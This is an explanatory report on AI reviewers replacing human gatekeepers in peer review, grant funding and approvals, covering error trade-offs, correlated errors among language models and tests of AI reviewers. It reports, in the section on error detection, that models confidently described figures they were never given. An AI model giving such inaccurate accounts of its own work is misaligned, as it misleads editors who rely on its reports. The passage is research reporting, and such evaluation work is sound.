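# When AI Replaces Human Reviewers in Peer Review, Grants, Claims and Safety Approval

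## What does it mean for AI to replace a reviewer?

Gatekeeping review is an assessment that decides whether to approve something, such as a paper for publication, a research proposal for funding, an insurance claim for payment, or a drug for sale. Humans used to do almost all of this work. Journals, research funders, insurers, regulators and AI companies now give some of it to AI reviewers, systems that assess a submission in place of a human reviewer or alongside one. Most AI reviewers run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write language. Using AI reviewers can change which mistakes occur, whether the people harmed can get them corrected, and what applicants do to get approved.

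Every such gate has five parts: a submission, a standard it has to meet, an assessor who compares the two, a decision, and a way for applicants to appeal if they think the decision is wrong. All five appear in a case from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, where software did some of the assessor's work and people made the decisions. Many papers submitted for its 2026 meeting cited works that did not exist, a common fault in LLM-written text. According to the organisers' retrospective on that year's review (ICLR, 2026), software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance on real papers with translated titles, so area chairs, the senior reviewers who each oversee a batch of papers, checked the flags, and the programme chairs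 then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal if they thought the flag was a mistake.

### Two kinds of mistake

A false acceptance lets through a submission that falls short of the standard, and a false rejection stops one that meets it. The table shows a hypothetical gate with 1,000 submissions and 300 places to fill.

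| | Meets the standard | Falls short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 210 | 90 (false acceptances) | 300 |
| Rejected | 90 (false rejections) | 610 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The reviewer at this gate gets 820 of the 1,000 right. If the reviewer became stricter and accepted only 200, of which 160 met the standard, false acceptances would fall from 90 to 40 and false rejections would rise from 90 to 140. The reviewer would still get 820 right, so accuracy would remain 82% even though the errors would affect different people.

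Institutions weigh false rejection and false acceptance differently. When a funder wrongly rejects a grant, the researcher loses some months and science may lose a good idea, but the researcher can apply again and the money goes to another project. A regulator that wrongly approves a drug may learn of the mistake from people the drug has injured. Drug regulators therefore put much more weight on avoiding false acceptance.

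A drug regulator can be too cautious, since patients also die waiting for a drug that works. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive*, a study of US drug approval, uses data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm from approving a drug that doesn't work and from rejecting one that does. The standard statistical threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. The threshold that minimizes expected harm is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is terminal and which the study treats as having no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, 2.5% is already too lax. So even within one agency, there is no single right balance between the two errors for an AI reviewer to copy.

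False rejections are also harder to detect than false approvals. An unsafe drug or a fraudulent paper may be discovered after approval or publication, but few institutions follow up on what they rejected. An AI reviewer whose mistakes are mostly false rejections could therefore look accurate for years.

### Four degrees of automation

"AI now reviews the applications" can describe very different arrangements because, as *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) puts it, "evaluation automation covers systems with very different levels of authority". Engineers have graded automation for decades. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, running from full human control to full computer control. Four degrees of automation are enough to describe gatekeeping.

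1. AI advises the reviewer. A person reads the submission and judges it, with the machine's comments to hand. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a pilot of this kind, in which the AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human.
2. AI sorts the queue. The machine settles which submissions people see first, or look at closely, or see at all. ICLR's reference check belongs here. When the sorting removes submissions before full review, it is called triage.
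3. AI recommends and a person signs. The machine produces a verdict, which takes effect once somebody approves it.
4. AI decides alone. Nobody looks at the case unless the applicant complains.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar ladder for peer review, parallel to the levels of driving automation. It starts earlier, with AI as a tool that authors use before they submit. Higher up, it separates an AI reviewer that only checks proofs and experiments from one that also rates the paper. At the most automated end of this supporting role, AI writes every review, and a human area chair, who may not have read the paper, studies the reviews and decides.

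Most disputes about AI gatekeeping are about how far the AI has actually replaced the human reviewer. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks with scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. Members of the public challenged the practice in a German court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that if banks give the score "a determining role" in granting credit, the score itself counts as an automated decision, which EU law prohibits in principle. The German court thought the banks did give it that role. It still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, but the score was not exempt as mere advice just because a bank did the lending.

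Sorting can also become deciding. If an institution has time to read only the top half of a ranked list, the ranking has in effect decided to reject the bottom half, even if the policy calls it sorting. Sometimes an institution does not know how far AI has replaced its reviewers. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, in breach of conference policy. Officially, these reviews were all human judgments, although the organisers had required reviewers to disclose any use of LLMs, ran two detectors over all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged.

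Job titles and policy documents are therefore weak evidence of whether AI has replaced a reviewer. It is more useful to know whether the person who signs the decision has read the submission, and how often that person departs from the AI's recommendation.

### Why institutions automate

Submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, up from about 15,000 the year before. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) gives 28,000 and 12,000, but by either count submissions roughly doubled. The conference needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading AI conference, grew more slowly, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025,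 according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

The latest jump is the largest, from 18,791 reviewed papers for ICLR 2026 to 40,458 for ICLR 2027. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report these counts and estimate that, at three hours a review, the first round alone took 188 working years of qualified people's time. Even so, each paper got about three reviews, down from about four in the previous four years.

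Research funders face the same pressure. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon gathered figures from 12 partner funders of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in six countries. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025. Increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. The success rate therefore fell to little more than a quarter of what it had been.

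Rees and Wilsdon think AI has played a significant part in these increases, because the sharp rises began soon after ChatGPT launched. But they also concede, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*, that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether or how AI use explains the change. Arbuzov and colleagues say that easier writing with AI is a common explanation for the increase at ICLR, but that nothing in their data tests it. The British figures start before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot explain all of the increase there. If AI explains much of the increase elsewhere, institutions are buying AI reviewers to handle a workload that AI writing helped create, and making submissions easier to review will not by itself stop that workload from growing.

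### How consistent are human reviewers?

The human reviewers an AI replaces also make mistakes. NeurIPS has twice measured how much its reviewers' decisions depend on luck by sending the same papers to two committees. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these are still the only direct measurements of how often new reviewers would reverse a conference's decision.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). They randomly picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions for two committees to review. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that each committee had the right expertise. Each committee ran the full process independently, including a separate written reply from the authors. Of the 166 papers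 that finished, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43.

In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test at the 2021 conference, which had 9,122 submissions. They duplicated a random tenth of the papers, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split them at random between the two copies. The committees did not know that a second copy existed, but the papers' submitters did and had instructions to answer each set of reviews independently.

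| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of them, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, which is better than chance but closer to chance than to perfect agreement. That figure slightly understates disagreement because the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

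The committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers, which was enough to change half the accepted list because few papers were accepted. They agreed mainly on which papers to reject.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might be bumped up or down, and if those near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. In other cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. A checker that doesn't tire ought to help with such oversights.

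Differences of opinion are another matter. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a sum of three terms,

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

where *f* is the quality that all reviewers of the paper see in it, *b* is the individual reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and *ε* is that reviewer's personal view of that paper. The variances came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is out of the way, half of the variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. Reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as rigour, and reasonable people differ about those. An AI reviewer does not make that half disappear. It puts one opinion, applied to everybody, where there used to be several.

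Studies differ on whether human reviewing has become less consistent as conferences have grown. Beygelzimer and colleagues saw no sign of a decline between 2014 and 2021. Huang used the public scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate disagreement at 20–25%, and found no robust trend. Arbuzov and colleagues do find a decline, in the ratings that reviewers give before any discussion. In their model, two readings of the same paper correlated 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027, where 1 would mean identical readings and 0 unrelated ones. The model also implies that a rerun of ICLR 2027 would accept 47% of the accepted papers again, down from 56% for 2023, and that a paper in the top tenth for quality now has a one in four chance of rejection, up from one in eight. This conflicts with Huang's result less than it seems to, because Huang used final scores, which reviewers settle after seeing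 one another's opinions, and Arbuzov and colleagues see no trend in final scores either. Discussion may hide the decline more than it repairs it. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them.

An AI reviewer should be compared with this record, not with an ideal of perfect review that no committee has met. Jayaram and colleagues already cite the 23% when they consider handing peer review to AI entirely. But the 23% measures disagreement, not error, so a machine could beat it and still review badly. As Cortes and Lawrence put it, "Consistency does not imply correctness". Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists, for example, would agree every time. Copies of one model could share a subtler bad rule and all be wrong about the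 same papers, which is known as correlated error. Human reviewers' scores are not an answer key either. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between scores and later citations among the 414 accepted papers from 2014 that they followed up, though they did find a correlation among the 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets. They concluded that the 2014 process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. An AI reviewer trained to match human scores would inherit that weakness, and one tested against those scores would be rated more highly for sharing it.

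## How do the errors of AI reviewers differ from those of human panels?

A reviewer can misjudge a submission through bias or through noise. Bias leans the same way across many cases, as when a reviewer scores every paper half a point too high. Noise is scatter, too high on one paper and too low on the next. The usual measure of total error, the mean squared error, is the average squared gap between the score and the true quality, and it splits exactly into the two parts:

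mean squared error = bias² + variance

A reviewer with a bias of 0.5 points and a variance of 1 has a mean squared error of 1.25. Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the variance, because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. It doesn't reduce a bias they all share, so if a hundred reviewers are each half a point too generous, their average will be too.

### How much does a panel help?

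The cancelling depends on reviewers making different mistakes. Take a panel of *n* reviewers whose errors each have variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds up *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*² each, then divides by *n*². That simplifies to

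variance of the panel's average error = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding reviewers shrinks (1 − *r*)/*n* towards zero but leaves *r* unchanged. The remaining error comes from mistakes that reviewers share about a particular paper. They might all overrate one paper because it reads fluently and underrate another because its topic is out of fashion. Such mistakes can balance out over many papers, so they need not show up as bias, but a larger panel does not correct them for any one paper.

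Four human reviewers with *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.1 have a panel variance of 0.325, about a third of a single reviewer's. If *r* is 0.6, the variance is 0.70, and adding more reviewers can't reduce it below 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this result to Clemen and Winkler (1986) and Kish (1965). Kish's version gives the number of independent reviewers equivalent to a correlated panel, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. Four reviewers with *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation is equivalent to more than 1.7.

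AI reviewers' errors probably correlate more than people's do, which raises a panel's variance, but each AI reviewer may also be less noisy. Four AI reviewers with *s*² = 0.4 and *r* = 0.6 have a panel variance of 0.28, lower than the human panel's 0.325. Even then, if the human panel had no bias, an AI bias of just over 0.21 points would give the AI panel the larger mean squared error. An institution comparing the two panels therefore needs to know the variance of individual reviewers, the correlation between their errors, and the bias of each panel.

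Yes-or-no votes behave a little differently from averaged scores. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, the error rate of its majority verdict approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause pushes the members' chance of being right below one half. If shared causes never do that, they only slow the panel's convergence on the truth. If a certain style of writing misleads most runs of a model on 5% of papers, the majority vote of a thousand runs will get those papers wrong.

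### Why agreement can mislead

Nobody can calculate *r* from the scores alone, because an error is the difference between a score and the truth. Two reviewers who agree may both have seen the same real strength, or may both have mistaken the same weakness for a strength. The model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS scores has the same limit, because its term *f*, the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, includes any mistakes they all make.

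Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the mistakes that agreement conceals. If two reviewers wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bad submissions, and those errors correlate at *r*, then

share that both wrongly accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose one reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of bad submissions and another wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of the bad submissions. If their errors correlate at *r* = 0.3, both will accept about 2.5%, and the most they could both accept is 5%. An institution that knew only each reviewer's error rate could not tell which case it was in, even though the last lets through ten times as many bad submissions as the first.

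Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims from five datasets. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also devised a way to detect shared errors without an answer key, by giving each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because this looks the same as a confident correct answer.

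A model's agreement with itself is also an unreliable sign that it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, 50 for each case. In one set of results, answers were highly consistent on 77% of the science entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Models from different companies also shared these consistent errors more often than chance would predict. If a journal runs one AI reviewer five times and gets five similar verdicts, it has evidence that the reviewer is consistent, but the verdicts may still be wrong.

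### When many gates use the same model

The same reasoning applies across institutions. A rejected author can try another journal, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that this is a real second chance when the reviewers are human. Suppose five institutions each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, about 3 in every 10,000 good applicants will be rejected by all five (0.2⁵). If all five use the same model in the same way, that number rises to 2,000.

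Bad applicants also get second chances. If each journal wrongly accepts 20% of bad papers, a bad paper sent to five independent journals has a 67% chance of being accepted by at least one, compared with 20% if the journals judge identically. Variety between gates therefore protects good applicants from false rejection but increases false acceptances. This trade-off is more acceptable for research grants than for drug approvals.

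Monoculture means that many decision makers rely on the same or similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a common vendor. If both use the vendor, the second firm gets the runner-up on the same list, whereas its own ranking would add new information. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of vendor accuracy at which each firm does better by using the vendor, whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings. This happens only when the vendor's advantage is modest, since a near-perfect ranking would help everyone.

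In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often a person fails with every decision maker and divided that rate by the rate that independent failures would produce. The ratio is 1 for independent gates and 625 for the five identical gates above. They then trained sets of models on credit and census data, sometimes giving every model in a set the same training examples and sometimes giving each its own. Sharing examples generally raised the ratio but barely changed the models' error rates, so an audit of each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit of group averages could miss it too.

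Sharing a model, rather than training data, gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on a common base model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. How developers adapted the base model also affected how much the failures overlapped. Two institutions that buy from the same AI company may therefore make less similar mistakes than their shared supplier would suggest, particularly if they adapt the model differently.

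Raghavan has since co-written the most thorough reply to the critics of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of places is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not the gates share a model. A candidate ranked second by one firm may be first on the same list at another once the top candidate has taken a job. The arithmetic of the five gates applies where each gate has a fixed pass mark and no fixed number of places. A funder with a set budget is closer to having fixed places, while a drug regulator or a benefits office is closer to having a fixed pass mark. The number of gates an applicant can try also matters. A paper can go to dozens of journals, but a patient usually has one insurer, so it makes little difference to the patient whether other insurers use the same model.

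Hedden and Raghavan also ran simulations with 1,000 candidates, in which firms shared a single estimate of each candidate's quality, made independent estimates, or averaged their independent estimates and all used the result. Averaging gave the best hires, separate estimates came a close second, and the single shared estimate came last. A monoculture can therefore outperform separate estimates if it combines varied sources, but someone has to fund all of those sources. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss from monoculture in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to "pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

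Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most persuasive. A system that always picks what currently looks best gathers no evidence about the kinds of candidate it passes over. In their simulations, several separate systems were better than one at eventually identifying the better of two options, because an unlucky start in one system did not affect the others. A research funder's job includes backing ideas that do not yet look promising, so this missing evidence may do more harm than any single wrong rejection.

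### How strongly do language models' errors correlate?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured, across more than 350 models, how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions from one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions from another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would attract people too.

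A third dataset in the same study is closer to gatekeeping. Twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. That figure probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because an odd human rating counts as an error for both models.

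Goel, Strüber and colleagues used a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracies alone from their observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same band. Mistakes overlapped more among more accurate models, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If this trend continues, *s*² in the panel formula will fall and *r* will rise as models improve.

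Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as a panel of judges. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so by Kish's formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

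Kohli drew ten human labels per item from three such datasets and estimates that these panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39. However, the comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer. A mistake that most people make counts as correct, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that human judges share errors, such as overrating attractive job candidates and underrating those with foreign accents.

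An average correlation can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction. Some problems are apparently hard for all models, and pairwise correlations don't capture this.

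The pattern holds in work closer to reviewing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs and a different kind of AI judge graded against written criteria and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The criteria may be part of the cause, since human raters follow unwritten conventions and the AI judges may all read the text too literally. For peer review itself, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores correlate 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores.

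Kim and colleagues used their CV ratings to simulate how often applicants are rejected by every firm. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of candidates for the same job description. If the firms had picked candidates at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With a randomly chosen LLM at each firm, about 20% got none, though some of these were presumably poor candidates. If every firm had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%, so using different models left far fewer applicants without an interview. When the simulation limited each firm to one hire, the best hires were made when firms used the latest model from each AI company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

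### Can different models, prompts or personas restore independence?

An institution can try to reduce correlated error by using models from different companies or giving one model different instructions, but using different companies helps less than one might expect. On an easier set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair.

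Gorbett and colleagues tested how pairing models from different families affects false acceptances, using verdicts read from the models' internal activations. Mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. According to their formula, this is because part of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, which a change of supplier does not necessarily lower.

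Kohli also varied how the panel worked:

| Change to the panel of nine | Independent votes it was worth |
|---|---|
| None | 2.18 |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 2.15 |
| More randomness in the answers | 2.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 1.94 |
| Only the best judge from each of the seven families | 1.93 |

None of the prompt changes helped, and asking for reasoning made the errors more alike. The correlation therefore does not come from one unlucky wording. But all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment does not show what would happen if every judge had a different one. Kohli also did not test personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person.

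Personas make LLM output more varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they made ideas more diverse across runs of a model. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), personas based on real survey responses raised the initial diversity of opinion in groups of LLMs from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with 18.8 for human groups. But during deliberation, human participants converged in their preferences, while the LLMs converged in the considerations they accepted. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that personas were the least stable way of prompting for labelling tasks on which people disagree, and often the worst. They sometimes shifted the model's answers away from those of the group it was meant to represent.

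This kind of variety can lower the correlation between reviewers' errors and still make a panel worse. Suppose personas add random scatter of variance 0.4 to each of the four AI reviewers discussed earlier, who had *s*² = 0.4 and *r* = 0.6. Each reviewer's variance doubles to 0.8 and the correlation halves to 0.3. But the panel's variance rises from 0.28 to 0.38, because the shared part of the error, *rs*² = 0.24, stays the same and the scatter adds more noise. A vendor that advertises a low correlation between its AI reviewers should also have to say how accurate each of them is.

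Combining models works in some conditions. Chen found that a varied group beats repeated runs of one model when the members are equally good. A panel also protects an institution that doesn't know which model is best, since finding out requires cases with known answers. The strongest positive result comes from forecasting. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of real events and used 160 questions with known outcomes to fit weights for combining their answers. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination beat every individual model as well as simple averages. In Kohli's experiments, by contrast, weighting the judges by past accuracy hardly improved on a plain majority vote. Weighting may have helped more in Douven's study partly because a probability carries more information than a vote.

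Douven's method needs past cases whose correct answers are now known. Forecasters get these automatically, because they can see whether the event they predicted happened. Few gatekeepers follow up on what they rejected, so weights fitted to their records would reflect false acceptances but largely miss false rejections. To fit the weights properly, a funder would have to support some proposals that its reviewers had rejected and track how they turned out.

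## How well do AI reviewers judge scientific papers?

Most papers have no established correct assessment to compare a review with, so researchers have asked people to rate AI reviews, planted errors in papers for the AI to find, and compared AI scores with human scores and decisions. Recent AI reviewers do well when people rate their comments, but they are less reliable at finding errors, and their scores are a weak basis for choosing papers.

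### The AAAI-26 pilot

In the largest live trial, at AAAI's 2026 conference, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas and colleagues built the system on GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable model, and it reviewed each paper in five steps.

1. Software converted the PDF to text, with equations and tables in a form the model could read. The model received both versions, because in early tests it had misread equations and tables in the PDF alone.
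2. The model examined the paper in five stages: its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage had its own instructions and built on the results of earlier stages. The model could run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web for related published work to assess significance.
3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
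4. It reread the draft against the paper, looking for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations.
5. It revised the draft to fix these problems.

A second model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people checked the reviews it flagged. The run took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, Biswas and colleagues found no invented references and only one faulty citation, which gave the wrong venue for a real paper.

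Senior committee members could read the AI's review when they decided which papers went on to a second phase of reviewing, so it could affect the outcome even though the AI gave no scores and replaced no human. But only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

That survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews had higher average ratings than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest differences for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

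People chose whether to respond, so the results may not represent everyone at the conference. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did. Some authors may also have marked down human reviewers for giving them low scores, which the AI never did.

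Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on known errors. They had a model plant 783 of them in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, then compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
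| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The staged process helped with every type of error, but it still did worst on errors of significance. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of them, and the final review left out some of those. No human reviewed the altered papers, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether people would have done better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that suggests the human standard may be low. Only one of 79 human reviews at a major machine learning conference identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

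### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

Other studies with planted errors report detection rates from 12% to more than 70%. The lowest rate comes from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Without that instruction, neither model detected any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

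Alharbi gave the models some papers as text alone and told them to mark figures as impossible to assess, yet half of the reviews described figures the models had never received. An editor therefore couldn't assume that a confident comment about a figure meant the AI had looked at it. When the models received the figures, they gave higher scores and found fewer errors.

Both of Alharbi's models are well behind the current ones, and the choice of model matters a lot. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a benchmark from November 2026, the detection rates of three leading LLMs given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. The benchmark also found that tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. On astrophysics papers, a system that had to look up citations caught far more citation errors than any other system. On machine learning papers, whose literature the models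 seemed to have learned better, it did no better than the best single LLM.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial tools on 100 errors planted in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. Combining AI reviewers helped much more here than in most of the voting experiments described earlier, because only one system had to notice each error, whereas a vote needs most of the panel to be right. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

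Pooling also adds up false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested the systems on unaltered papers and found false-positive rates below 10% for most of them. Even a rate that low can be a problem when a flag can block a paper. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers have a serious error, and an AI reviewer flags 70% of those and 10% of the sound papers. It will flag 35 flawed papers and 95 sound ones. A person can tell them apart if each flag comes with a reason, but rejecting every flagged paper would mean rejecting mostly sound ones.

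Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested a review system built on Claude Sonnet 4 with 1,164 contradictions that a model had inserted into conference papers. With four reviews per paper, the system found more than 70% of the contradictions in papers' main claims, and fewer of those in minor details. They then tested it on papers withdrawn by their authors because of errors. The reviews matched the author's stated reason in 16% of cases, or 26% if similar criticisms counted.

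Part of that drop comes from the change of subject, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and the system was designed for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices were also too vague to match. But a planted contradiction leaves the correct statement elsewhere in the paper, while authors who make a real mistake usually build the rest of the paper on it. Detection rates are therefore probably higher for planted errors than for real ones.

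### Are the written criticisms any good?

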